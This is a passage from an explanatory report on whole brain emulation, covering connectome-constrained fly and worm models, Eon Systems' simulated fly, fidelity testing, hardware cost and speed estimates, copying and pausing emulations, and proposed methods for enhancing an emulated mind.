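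In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the part of a fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They combined partial wiring maps into one typical pattern and repeated it across the eye, so the model's wiring was not that of any individual fly. Treating neurons of the same type as identical left 734 unknown numbers, which they set by training the model to work out how things were moving in short film sequences, without using any recordings from real neurons.

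Because different settings might work equally well, the researchers trained 50 versions of the model, studied the ten that did best, and compared the results with 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction from the ten best versions was right for all 32 neuron types whose preference was already known. Versions with the right wiring and random settings also predicted these preferences well, but they did badly at predicting which direction of motion each neuron prefers, so the success on direction came from training.

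The same study shows how training can go wrong. Real T4c neurons respond to upward motion. The simulated ones did too in some of the 50 versions, but in others they responded to downward motion or had no preference. The average error was 5.297 for the correct versions and 5.316 for the reversed ones, a difference of less than half a percent. Versions with identical wiring and almost the same performance therefore worked differently inside.

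A recording can often show which versions of a model are right. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the versions in which T4c had its real preference, those versions also predicted two other types of neuron correctly. In artificial networks, they found that training is more likely to recover the true activity when each neuron connects to few others. The correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. Adding rough measurements of each connection's strength raised it above 0.9 in both cases. This is encouraging for emulation because brains are sparsely connected.

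The worm shows that even a very detailed model needs training. BAAIWorm, published in December 2024, connects 136 neurons involved in sensing and movement to a simulated body that wriggles toward an attractive target. Its developers began with measured cell shapes, ion channels and wiring. This gave them the right structure but not realistic activity, as they explain in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*. Although researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, the developers still had to fit both the strength of the connections and whether each one was excitatory or inhibitory.

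More data would reduce the guesswork. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It compares 12 landmark simulations and finds that most are strong on connectivity and weak on tests of behaviour. Nobody has recorded a whole brain at the level of single cells in any species.

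The problem would be worse with a human donor. Researchers can record from a fly and then scan it, but they could record only a tiny fraction of a person's neurons before death. They would have to fill in the rest with typical parameters for each cell type, or train the model to match the donor's behaviour. A model trained that way could act convincingly like the donor but work differently inside, which would weaken the case that it has the donor's values.

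### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) presented the fly as an early step toward uploading people and raised the possibility that the fly might have experiences. The video drew millions of views, and many people took it to show that the company had uploaded a fly.

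Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), appeared two days later and is much more modest. The team combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' vision model and an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain model, calculates the response and uses it to update the body's movements.

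The brain model controls the legs indirectly. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon reads only a handful of them. Two control steering, another controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron should affect the body. The vision model has little influence on what the simulated fly does, and Eon calls its activity "decorative". The simulation largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

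| Model | Measured in animals | Trained or fitted | Chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Wiring, with transmitters predicted from images | Effect of one synapse | The same simple equation for every neuron |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Wiring between 64 cell types | 734 numbers, from a motion task | Repeating one pattern across the eye |
| BAAIWorm | Cell shapes, ion channels and wiring | Strength and sign of connections | Which 136 neurons to include |
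| Eon Systems | Wiring, from the two fly models above | Walking, from imitation of real flies | Links from senses to brain and from brain to body |

Neuroscientists objected that almost any brain model might have produced a similar video. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* (2026), Srinivas Turaga, whose group helped build the vision model, argued that a random network connected to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) adds that a body that can already walk can hide errors in the brain model. Carboncopies is a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, so it has no obvious reason to play down a real success.

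Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, tested the idea by connecting a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the simulated fly walked realistically.

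This shows that realistic walking is weak evidence of an accurate brain, but it doesn't show exactly what happened in Eon's model. Eon had published no paper or code, so Brunton and colleagues had to design their own training. The journal eLife's reviewers of *The digital sphinx* also wanted the test repeated with random or shuffled wiring. One reviewer pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the network might have actually used the worm's rhythm, and that behaviour without a rhythm might be harder to fake.

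Eon's demonstration also lacks the shuffling test. Shiu and colleagues had already used that test to show that the fly's wiring matters for starting to feed, and their evidence applies to the embodied fly too. The fly's walking adds little further evidence that the wiring matters. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 research and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

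A better link between brain and body will require more than the brain's wiring. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026. The map suggests that many local circuits share control of behaviour, so replacing everything below the brain with a trained controller removes part of the system that an emulation is meant to copy.

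### Slightly wrong plasticity rules

A human emulation with no plasticity rules would fail quickly and obviously. One with slightly wrong rules could be more dangerous, because it might pass every early test and then change. The closest comparison may be a person who takes a mind-altering drug for years. The emulation would be recognisable and coherent, but it might learn and handle emotions differently, and gradually develop a different personality.

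Some people can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery, which suggests that moment-to-moment thought survives fairly crude errors. But quite small chemical changes can affect memory and emotion. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and lack of sleep interferes with storing what someone has learned.

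This evidence is only suggestive, because benzodiazepines and antidepressants also change how neurons signal from moment to moment, so their effects don't isolate plasticity. Many people take antidepressants for years without seeming like different people to their friends. The comparison could also be too optimistic, because a drug acts on a working brain that can partly compensate for it, and most people can stop taking it. A modelling error would affect the copy all the time and might push it into a state that no living brain could reach.

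Small errors can also build up. Suppose a synapse changes once a second, and each time the model makes it one part in a million stronger than it should be. After 30 days, the synapse would be about 13 times as strong as it should be. Real brains have processes that pull activity back toward a normal level, and including them in the model might limit the errors. But these processes are also plasticity rules that modellers would have to get right.

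Even a mild change that affected guilt, anger or concern for other people could matter for the plan to build AI with human values. A later section covers what drugs do to moral judgement.

### What a fidelity test would have to show

An emulation has to match a brain's internal processes as well as its behaviour. Carboncopies therefore asks whether the model's activity matches the animal's, whether the model moves between states as the animal does, and whether it carries the memories of a particular individual. A human copy would need to pass all three tests, and the donor would no longer be alive for comparison.

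Memory is the easiest to test. Before the scan, the donor could write down private memories and seal the record, so that nobody could use it to train the model. A copy that recalled those memories correctly would have got them from the scan. The copy should also forget or misremember some things, as the donor would, because perfect recall would be a sign that it was not working like a human brain.

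Testing internal activity is harder. Researchers could compare the copy's activity with recordings from the donor's living brain, but those would show only the average activity of large groups of neurons. They could also check whether the copy responds normally to simulated sleep loss, hunger or a familiar drug. Those responses depend on chemistry that simple models omit, so they might expose errors that ordinary conversation would not.

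The tests would then have to continue for months. The copy should learn new skills at about the donor's old rate, keep some of what it learned, recover from bad news and become attached to new people. People also change over months, so the testers would need to know how much change is normal for this donor. They could find out by giving the donor the same tests repeatedly for several years before the scan. Even then, some of the change might be how the donor would naturally react to the upheaval of waking up as a copy.

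Modellers could separate the two by running several copies with slightly different plasticity rules, all consistent with the laboratory evidence, and giving them similar experiences. If the copies developed noticeably different characters, modellers would not yet know the rules well enough to trust any of the copies. If they stayed alike, the remaining uncertainty in the rules would probably matter less, though the copies could still share an error.

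Researchers could try this on animals first. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly in three to eight years. Researchers could then go beyond the roadmap's check for a trained response by comparing how a fly's copy learns and forgets with how its living siblings do. With mice, they could run tests over months and study some social behaviour. But animal tests could not show whether a human copy would still keep its promises after a year.

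## Running an emulation: hardware, cost, speed and copies

A human-scale model needs one of the largest computers in the world, and testing a copy for months means running it on that computer for months. The size of the computer depends mostly on how much biology the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the hardware needed to run a human brain in real time at each level of detail.

| Level | Operations per second | Memory (petabytes) |
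|---|---|---|
| 3: average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 |
| 4: spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| 5: ion channels and voltages | 10²² | 10 |
| 6: neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 10: individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

The totals for levels 4 to 6, which most workshop participants favoured, span a factor of ten million. Each total is a product of rough counts. Level 5, for example, assumes 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps a second. Level 4 assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, each needing ten operations per step, at 1,000 steps a second. The level 4 figures multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is ten times the printed total and much closer to recent estimates.

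Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when $1 million would buy a computer fast enough for level 4. They got 2019 by extrapolating the trend for supercomputers and 2042 by extrapolating the trend for ordinary computers. The supercomputer trend did not hold. The American supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a machine in this class at $600 million.

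### From operations to chips

Zanichelli and colleagues work through two cases. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The more detailed one uses Hodgkin-Huxley equations with five compartments per neuron, and synapses that tire and recover with use. Data released with their report give about 3.45 million operations a second for each of these neurons and 80,000 for each synapse. For 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, that makes

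neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹

or 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total, 98% of them for synapses. Neither case includes lasting plasticity, so both describe frozen emulations.

Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick for AI hardware, performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. The detailed case would need about 209,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, could be enough, because its theoretical peak is 10²⁰ operations a second. But that peak relies on circuits built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, which are not much use for simulating a brain's sparse, irregular connections. Without those circuits, the cluster reaches between half and nearly all of the required speed, depending on the numerical precision.

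Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. If each synapse takes 16 bytes and the program reads all of them 10,000 times a second, it has to move 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, so this would take 9 million chips. Engineers call this the memory wall. Every two years, processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4.

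Nearly all of those reads are unnecessary. A typical neuron fires about once to a few times a second, so at most steps no spike arrives at a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes the synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the program can calculate the current state in one go, using about 100 operations. At one spike a second, the synapses together need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 800 times fewer than before.

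The neurons still need 3 × 10¹⁷, because the variables in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations change continuously and the program has to keep recalculating them. The overall saving therefore can't exceed about 46-fold, although Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as several orders of magnitude. Delivering spikes between chips uses up some of the saving, so 25-fold may be more realistic. Even if lasting plasticity doubles the arithmetic, about 9,000 H100s could run the emulation at reduced precision.

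### Memory sets the size of the machine

Nine thousand chips could do the calculations, but they would not have enough memory to store every synapse, active or not. Modeling lasting plasticity roughly doubles the storage for each synapse to 32 bytes, because the model has to keep track of recent activity and chemical changes. For 170 trillion synapses, the total is 5.4 petabytes, though storing some of the numbers less precisely might reduce it to 3 or 4. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and rents for about $2 an hour.

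| Memory for the emulation | H100 chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 petabytes | 62,500 | $125,000 |
| 3 petabytes | 37,500 | $75,000 |
| 1.6 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 |

The figures of 20,000 chips and $40,000 an hour are a reasonable central estimate only if engineers can compress the model to between a third and a half of its size, most likely by deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model behaves the same way afterwards. Deleting synapses is especially risky in a model that learns, because a weak synapse may later become strong.

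The number of synapses is also uncertain. Schons says a model with 600 synapses per neuron has five to ten times too few, which implies that a human brain has between 260 and 520 trillion. That would raise the memory needed by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips, but for the simplest kind of neuron and without lasting plasticity. The two estimates agree because Schons leaves out details that the other estimate includes in compressed form, so neither confirms the other.

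El Capitan provides a rough check on the cost. It has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, which in theory is just enough to hold the uncompressed model. A $600 million machine used for five years costs about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff. Owning the hardware might therefore be several times cheaper than renting it, but an emulation would still be expensive.

Simulating the body and its surroundings adds very little computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual world would take several hundred trillion operations a second, and a body about a hundred trillion. Together they need around a thousandth of what the brain needs.

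### How fast an emulation could think

Much of the older interest in emulation came from the idea that spare computing power could make a copy think very quickly. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios in which hardware, scanning and neuroscience become ready at different times. If neuroscience comes last, computers have had decades to improve. In many such scenarios, $1 million buys enough computing power to run hundreds of emulations at once, and in extreme ones, billions. Sandberg pointed out that the surplus might instead run a few emulations very fast. With a thousandfold speed-up, an emulation would do a year of thinking in less than nine hours.

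However, more computing power doesn't automatically give more speed. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and each step depends on the one before. In real time, the machine has 100 microseconds to finish a step. At N times real time it has

100 / N microseconds.

With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons. Updating them for one step takes about 1.5 billion operations, or 11 microseconds at reduced precision. At five times real time, the machine has 20 microseconds per step, which leaves nine for synapses and messages between chips. At ten times, it has 10 microseconds, which is too little even to update the neurons. At a hundred times, it has one microsecond, roughly the time a single message takes to cross the network.

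A speed of five times real time is therefore plausible on this hardware, but optimistic. At full precision, updating the neurons alone takes 22 microseconds, which is too long to reach that speed. With the 25-fold saving and the doubling for plasticity assumed above, the limit is a little over twice real time. These figures support Sandberg and Bostrom's expectation that early emulations would run close to real time.

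Adding chips would cut the time spent on arithmetic but not the time spent sending messages between chips. Signals between distant neurons take a millisecond or more to arrive, so programmers could avoid part of the messaging time by having chips send the spikes from several time steps in one batch. Simpler neuron models or longer time steps would also speed up the emulation, if it stayed accurate.

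Bigger gains would probably need different hardware, with memory and processing side by side so that data hardly has to move. Neuromorphic chips already work this way. One of the largest neuromorphic systems, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching a human brain would take about 75 of these systems by neuron count, but about 1,300 by synapse count. Neuromorphic chips also suit simple spiking neuron models much better than Hodgkin-Huxley models.

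A thousandfold speed-up would also require a compact machine. Each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels only 30 metres in that time, less than the length of a large data centre. Physics doesn't forbid such a machine, since signals in the brain travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, but nobody has built anything close to one.

### The largest simulations so far

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to compute one second |
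|---|---|---|---|
| 27 ordinary processors, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 50 days |
| IBM Blue Gene, 2006 | 22 million, with six compartments each | 11 billion | 99 minutes |
| IBM Blue Gene, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 seconds |
| Fudan University, 14,012 GPUs, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 seconds |

The 2005 simulation had as many neurons and synapses as a human brain only because it generated the connections at random whenever they were needed, instead of storing them. This method cannot copy a particular person's brain.

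The Fudan simulation is the closest anyone has come to running a model on the scale of a human brain. According to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), it ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower at 30 times a second. Extending that trend suggests it would still run about 50 times slower than real time if its neurons hardly fired. The simulation used simplified neurons and fewer than a third of the 170 trillion synapses assumed above. Newer chips and event-driven software should be much faster, but real-time emulation on 20,000 chips remains a projection.

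The simulation was also far from an emulation. Schons reports that it covered only about five minutes of brain time, and that its wiring was a guess based on an MRI scan of one of the researchers. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports a correlation of over 0.65 between the model's activity and the real brain's during a visual task. Because the team had used brain recordings to adjust the model, the correlation is weak evidence that the model works the way the brain does.

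More recently, a German team showed that a spiking network the size of the human cerebral cortex could run on the JUPITER supercomputer. Futurism reports that the network has 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but does not give its speed.

### What an hour of thought would cost

At $40,000 an hour, an emulation running in real time costs 200 times as much as a senior professional paid $200 an hour. If the same machine ran the emulation at five times real time, an hour of thought would cost $8,000, still 40 times the professional's rate. A faithful copy would also need to sleep, and if it slept eight hours a day, each waking hour would cost 50% more.

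The hardware would have to become 200 times cheaper for an emulation running in real time to match the professional's rate. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar historically grew tenfold every 4.8 years. At that pace, the 200-fold improvement would take 11 years, though cheaper chips would also make other AI cheaper. Sandberg estimates that emulations would become competitive with human workers at roughly $1 million each.

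Language models are far cheaper than either. In 2026, leading models cost roughly $10 to $30 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, so it costs 3 to 9 cents, or $1 to $3 if the model first produces 100,000 tokens of reasoning. An emulation that took two hours to write the same memo would cost $80,000. The emulation's 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a language model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy, and each copy can serve many users at once.

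Part of the gap exists because an emulation has to reproduce how the brain works as well as what it can do. Open Philanthropy's central estimate was that about 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities without copying its mechanism. That is 14,000 times less than the detailed case above.

Engineers might close some of the gap by training a smaller network to imitate an emulation (distillation). The network could work well for predicting the next few seconds of behaviour. To learn how a person changes over a year, though, it would need year-long examples, and running the emulation for a year in real time costs about $350 million. The smaller network might also be only a simulation of the donor.

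### Copying, pausing and restoring

A person's skills normally take decades to acquire and disappear when the person dies. An emulation's skills would be stored as data, so the cost of scanning and testing one donor could be spread over any number of copies. Twenty copies of an engineer could work on twenty parts of a design at the same time. But they would not finish a single chain of reasoning any sooner than one copy would, and there is no known way to merge what they had learned into one mind.

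The supply of AI chips would limit the number of copies more than storage would. The world's AI chips at the end of 2026 are equivalent to roughly 40 million H100s. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100s, all of these chips could run 2,000 copies, and 1% of them could run 20. Without compression, the number of copies would fall by at least half.

Pausing an emulation is much cheaper than running it. Cloud storage costs about $20 per terabyte a month, so storing a 3.5-petabyte emulation would cost about $70,000 a month, less than the cost of running it for two hours. An owner could keep a specialist in storage for years and start it only when there was work. The emulation would experience no gap, but it would have to catch up on what it had missed. Testers could also stop an emulation in the middle of a decision, examine the state of every simulated neuron, and then let it continue without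 knowing it had been stopped.

Restoring a saved state would let testers repeat an experiment on the same mind. They could offer one copy a bribe and an identical copy an honest job, and compare what they do. They could ask the same question a hundred times without the emulation remembering the earlier attempts. Small random differences would make the copies diverge, so testers would need many runs to see the range of likely behaviour. If the program also saved its random numbers and performed every operation in the same order, testers could replay a single run exactly.

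An employer could use the same method to avoid paying for sleep, by starting a fresh copy from the same well-rested state each morning and deleting it in the evening. But each new copy would start without anything the earlier ones had learned from their work.

Copying also makes theft easier. A thief with a 100-gigabit connection could copy a 3.5-petabyte emulation in a little over three days, then use the person's memories and skills without their consent. Few thieves could run the stolen copy at full speed today, because that would take tens of thousands of chips, but cheaper hardware would remove that barrier.

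Saved states are most useful for undoing damage. If an emulation became unstable after a change to its mind, its operators could restore the version saved before it. This works well for sudden failures, but operators might not notice a slow change in character until they had overwritten every good backup, so they would need to keep some of the oldest.

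## Making an emulated mind smarter

No one has enhanced an emulation, and no human emulation exists, so the evidence about making one smarter comes from living people and animals, and from experiments on artificial neural networks. Running an emulation faster lets it do more thinking in a day, but it may still be unable to solve a problem that its donor could never solve. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers therefore does not count speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

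Easy gains in intelligence are probably rare. Benson-Tilsen (2024) calls the reason Algernon's law in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. If evolution could have made some change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably wouldn't have helped people leave more descendants. A change that raises intelligence should therefore have a hidden downside, unless evolution couldn't have made it.

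An emulation could avoid some of these drawbacks. In 2013, Kotrschal and colleagues reported breeding guppies for larger or smaller brains until the two groups differed in brain size by about 9%. The large-brained females did better on a numerical learning test, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. An emulation doesn't need a gut or a skull that fits through a birth canal, so its operators could accept tradeoffs that evolution selected against.

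### Measuring an improvement

Researchers who test a drug usually have to compare different people, and the differences between people hide small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each of two groups. For an improvement of 0.12, which is typical of the drugs discussed below, that is nearly 1,100 people per group.

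Operators of an emulation could start all the copies from one saved state, alter half of them, and give every copy a test that is new to all of them. If repeated runs of one mind vary only a fifth as much as different people do, the same improvement equals 0.6 standard deviations, and 44 copies per group are enough to detect it. But the result would apply only to that donor, and a change that helps one brain might harm another.

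Choosing the test is harder, because a copy can get better at hour-long puzzles without getting better at year-long research. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* identifies this as a key challenge even for modest methods, because people need a good reason to think that a method raises general intelligence at all.

### Training many copies and keeping the best

The mildest method changes what the emulation learns without altering the brain model. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, and using the best as the template for the next round. The operators would delete the rest to free the hardware.

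Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of schooling raises IQ scores by one to five points. Selecting the best of many copies adds a further gain. If the copies' results follow a bell curve, the best of 20 should be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average copy, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from a thousand copies to a million raises the gain from selection by only about half.

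These standard deviations are also small, because the copies start with the same brain and the same past. If the standard deviation is two IQ points, the best of 1,000 copies would be about six points above the average, or less if its result was partly luck. By the earlier estimate, all the AI chips in the world could run about 2,000 emulations, so running a million copies at once would take 500 times as many chips.

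The most likely outcome is an excellent specialist. An unaltered brain can learn only so much, and the winner has studied more after each round, so later rounds should improve it less.

### Simulated drugs and stimulation

A simulated drug would change how the model's receptors respond, or how much of a neurotransmitter its cells release. Operators could limit the change to one region of the brain, which a pill can't do. But the model would have to include this chemistry, which is level 6 on the roadmap's scale.

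The drugs that healthy people take to think better have small effects. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts and colleagues, 2020) pooled the trials. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12. On an IQ scale, those would be about three and two points. Amphetamine had no clear effect.

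Stimulants may not help at all with harder tasks. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people stimulants or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, people put in more effort but chose their moves less well and ended up with less valuable sets.

Stimulation is even easier to simulate. The standard equation for a neuron's voltage has a term for incoming current, and the operators would add to it in the neurons they choose. In living people, weak currents through the scalp reach a broad area and affect some people more than others. In a study of 72 adults over five days of mathematical training, Zacharopoulos and colleagues (2025) found that stimulating the front of the brain helped with learning calculations mainly in people whose frontal and parietal regions were weakly connected. Benson-Tilsen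 doubts that such methods raise the limit on anyone's insight, since people already think at their best on some days without them.

Stimulants help partly by relieving tiredness, which operators can also do by restoring a rested copy of the emulation. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) also describes editing out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. That might add many productive hours, but boredom is also one reason people abandon a hopeless approach.

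### Changing how neurons learn

Operators could also alter the plasticity rules, for example by making each pair of well-timed spikes strengthen a synapse by 2% instead of 1%. The best evidence that this can help comes from mice. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, Tang and colleagues (1999) gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of the NMDA receptor, which helps detect when two neurons are active together. After three days, the altered mice still recognised familiar objects that ordinary mice had largely forgotten. Later experiments showed that the altered mice were also more sensitive to lasting pain.

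Improving memory in a mouse is very different from improving reasoning in a person. Faster learning could also overwrite old memories, or strengthen so many synapses that the brain has seizures. Researchers would notice a seizure within minutes and could easily undo the change that caused it. A change that slowly distorts what the emulation learns would be much harder to detect, for the same reasons that an accidental error in the rules would be.

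Shulman suggests imitating genetic changes too. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and Benson-Tilsen reports that existing scores explain over 12% of the variation in IQ. The scores therefore correlate with IQ at about 0.35, which Benson-Tilsen rounds down to a third. Raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations would then raise its expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This assumes the relationship stays linear far outside the range found in living people, which nobody has tested.

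Little of that gain would carry over to a copied adult. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing the genes of adult brains could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active and some periods of learning have ended. Operators of an emulation could at least edit every cell, which current gene therapy can't do. But a polygenic score shows only which variants go with higher IQ, not what each variant does to a neuron, and an emulation that doesn't model gene expression couldn't represent the edit.

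### Adding brain tissue

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so enlarging it by a tenth would add under 2% to the brain's total, which the hardware could handle. Sotala points to correlations between brain size and intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, but the correlation in humans is weak. Pietschnig and colleagues estimated it at 0.24 in a 2015 analysis of more than 8,000 people. At that correlation, someone whose brain is roughly a tenth larger than average, or one standard deviation, would be expected to score less than four IQ points above average. Adding neurons may have an even smaller effect, since larger brains may also differ in other ways.

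New neurons are useful only if they connect to the right places. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay, who had spent several years researching these methods, warns that wrongly connected neurons are a bigger problem than having too few. When adult brains grow new fibres after an injury, the new fibres sometimes do more harm than the injury did. Benson-Tilsen adds that the limit may be communication between distant parts of the brain, and that the fibres that carry it take up about half of a human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's.

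Tissue added early in life may work better. Han and colleagues (2013) put human glial progenitor cells, which develop into the brain's supporting cells, into newborn mice. As adults, the mice learned faster than ordinary mice. Operators could try something similar by duplicating a patch of the donor's cortex, connecting it weakly, and letting the emulation train for months with increased plasticity. But the mice incorporated the added cells while growing up, and nobody knows whether an adult brain could do the same with added cortex.

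### Attaching software

A program could read the activity of chosen neurons, calculate something, and write the answer back as spikes. Benson-Tilsen objects that nobody knows how to write code that does something useful with a brain's internal signals. Any such link would also have to work better than letting the emulation use the same program through a keyboard and screen, as the donor did.

Sotala describes a more ambitious version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex". Just as the visual cortex recognises a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, a codic cortex would directly recognise two differently written programs as the same calculation. It might help a programmer a great deal, but its designers would have to work out which features of code to extract and how to present them to the rest of the brain.

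Adding software to an emulated mind could make it much smarter, because the software can keep improving. But Sotala and Yampolskiy relay Hugo de Garis's argument that the electronic part of such a hybrid could be so much more powerful than the brain that the result would barely differ from an ordinary AI. They think the hybrid has a better chance of staying roughly human if the extension is built on the brain's own architecture and integrated gradually.

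### Linking brains

In living people, the electrodes are the main obstacle to linking brains. According to Benson-Tilsen, current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. Implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, but greatly improving one person's problem-solving would probably take over a million. Linking two people might take about a hundredth as many. In an emulation, a new connection is only a new entry in a list, so operators could join two emulated brains with about 200 million fibres, as many as join the two halves of one brain.

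Engineers joining two emulated brains would still have to decide which neurons to connect. The two halves of a brain learn to use their connections as they grow up together, but two adult brains have each learned to represent the world in their own way. Two copies of one donor would understand each other's signals much better at first, but they would also know the same things and make the same mistakes, so there is less to gain from joining them.

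A fair test would compare the linked pair with two separate emulations that can talk, since both use the same hardware. Linked brains could exchange more information, with less delay, and might share half-formed thoughts that are hard to put into words. Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a link would make a pair of people much better at the hardest conceptual problems.

### Searching over random changes

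All of these methods need somebody to have an idea about what to change. An evolutionary search doesn't. A proposal from 2016 applies to emulations the same procedure that programmers use to evolve software:

1. **Vary.** Make many copies of a saved emulation and change each one slightly at random, for example in the strength of its connections or the properties of its neurons.
2. **Test.** Run every copy on difficult tasks for long enough to measure its general ability.
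3. **Select.** Keep the best copies and discard the others.
4. **Repeat.** Use the winners as the starting point for the next round.

The proposal adds two ways to limit the damage to the emulation's values. The operators could wait a long time between rounds, so that the improved copies can redesign the search to cause fewer side effects. Or they could stop once the copies are somewhat smarter than any human and have them design safe de novo AI.

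Most random changes to a brain would make it worse, and Shulman expects most altered copies to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that changes lower ability by an average of five IQ points, with a standard deviation of three. Out of 1,000 copies, only about 50 would be better than the original. If a test measured ability perfectly, the top scorer would on average be 4.7 points above the original. If test results had a correlation of 0.7 with true ability, the average gain would fall to 1.8 points. With only 20 copies and the same imperfect test, the top scorer would on average be one point below the original.

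Testing takes the most time. At $40,000 an hour, testing one copy on a month of real work would cost $29 million, so a round with 1,000 copies would cost $29 billion and occupy half the world's AI chips for the month. If an hour was enough to rule out the worst 950 copies, the cost would fall to about $1.5 billion, but so short a test might also rule out a copy that needed a week to adjust to a helpful change. Faster hardware would shorten the test for everyone outside, but the copies would still experience a full month, and unaltered emulations running at the same speed would still have a month to watch for trouble.

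How much a search through random changes could improve an emulated brain depends on how often such changes help. Robin Hanson, the economist who described a society of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016), expects little progress because brains are fragile. Some people can still think and speak after losing much of their brain, which shows that brains can survive large changes but doesn't show that random changes sometimes improve them.

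Experiments on artificial networks give some reason to think that small changes to an emulated mind might make it smarter. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the connection strengths of trained AI models and found many altered versions that did better on particular tasks. For some tasks, most of the random changes raised accuracy. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a random search that found versions of 12 out of 18 models that were better at school mathematics problems. On average, 20% of the altered versions were better.

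Some of the benefit may come from trying many versions, keeping the best and combining their answers by vote. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) reports that the same selection and voting also improve results substantially when noise is added to a model's outputs instead of its connections. These searches found specialists, and selecting an emulation by its score on one kind of test could easily do the same, making it worse at everything the test left out. The networks are very different from brains, so the 20% figure is no guide to what would happen in an emulation.

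### Which methods could keep working

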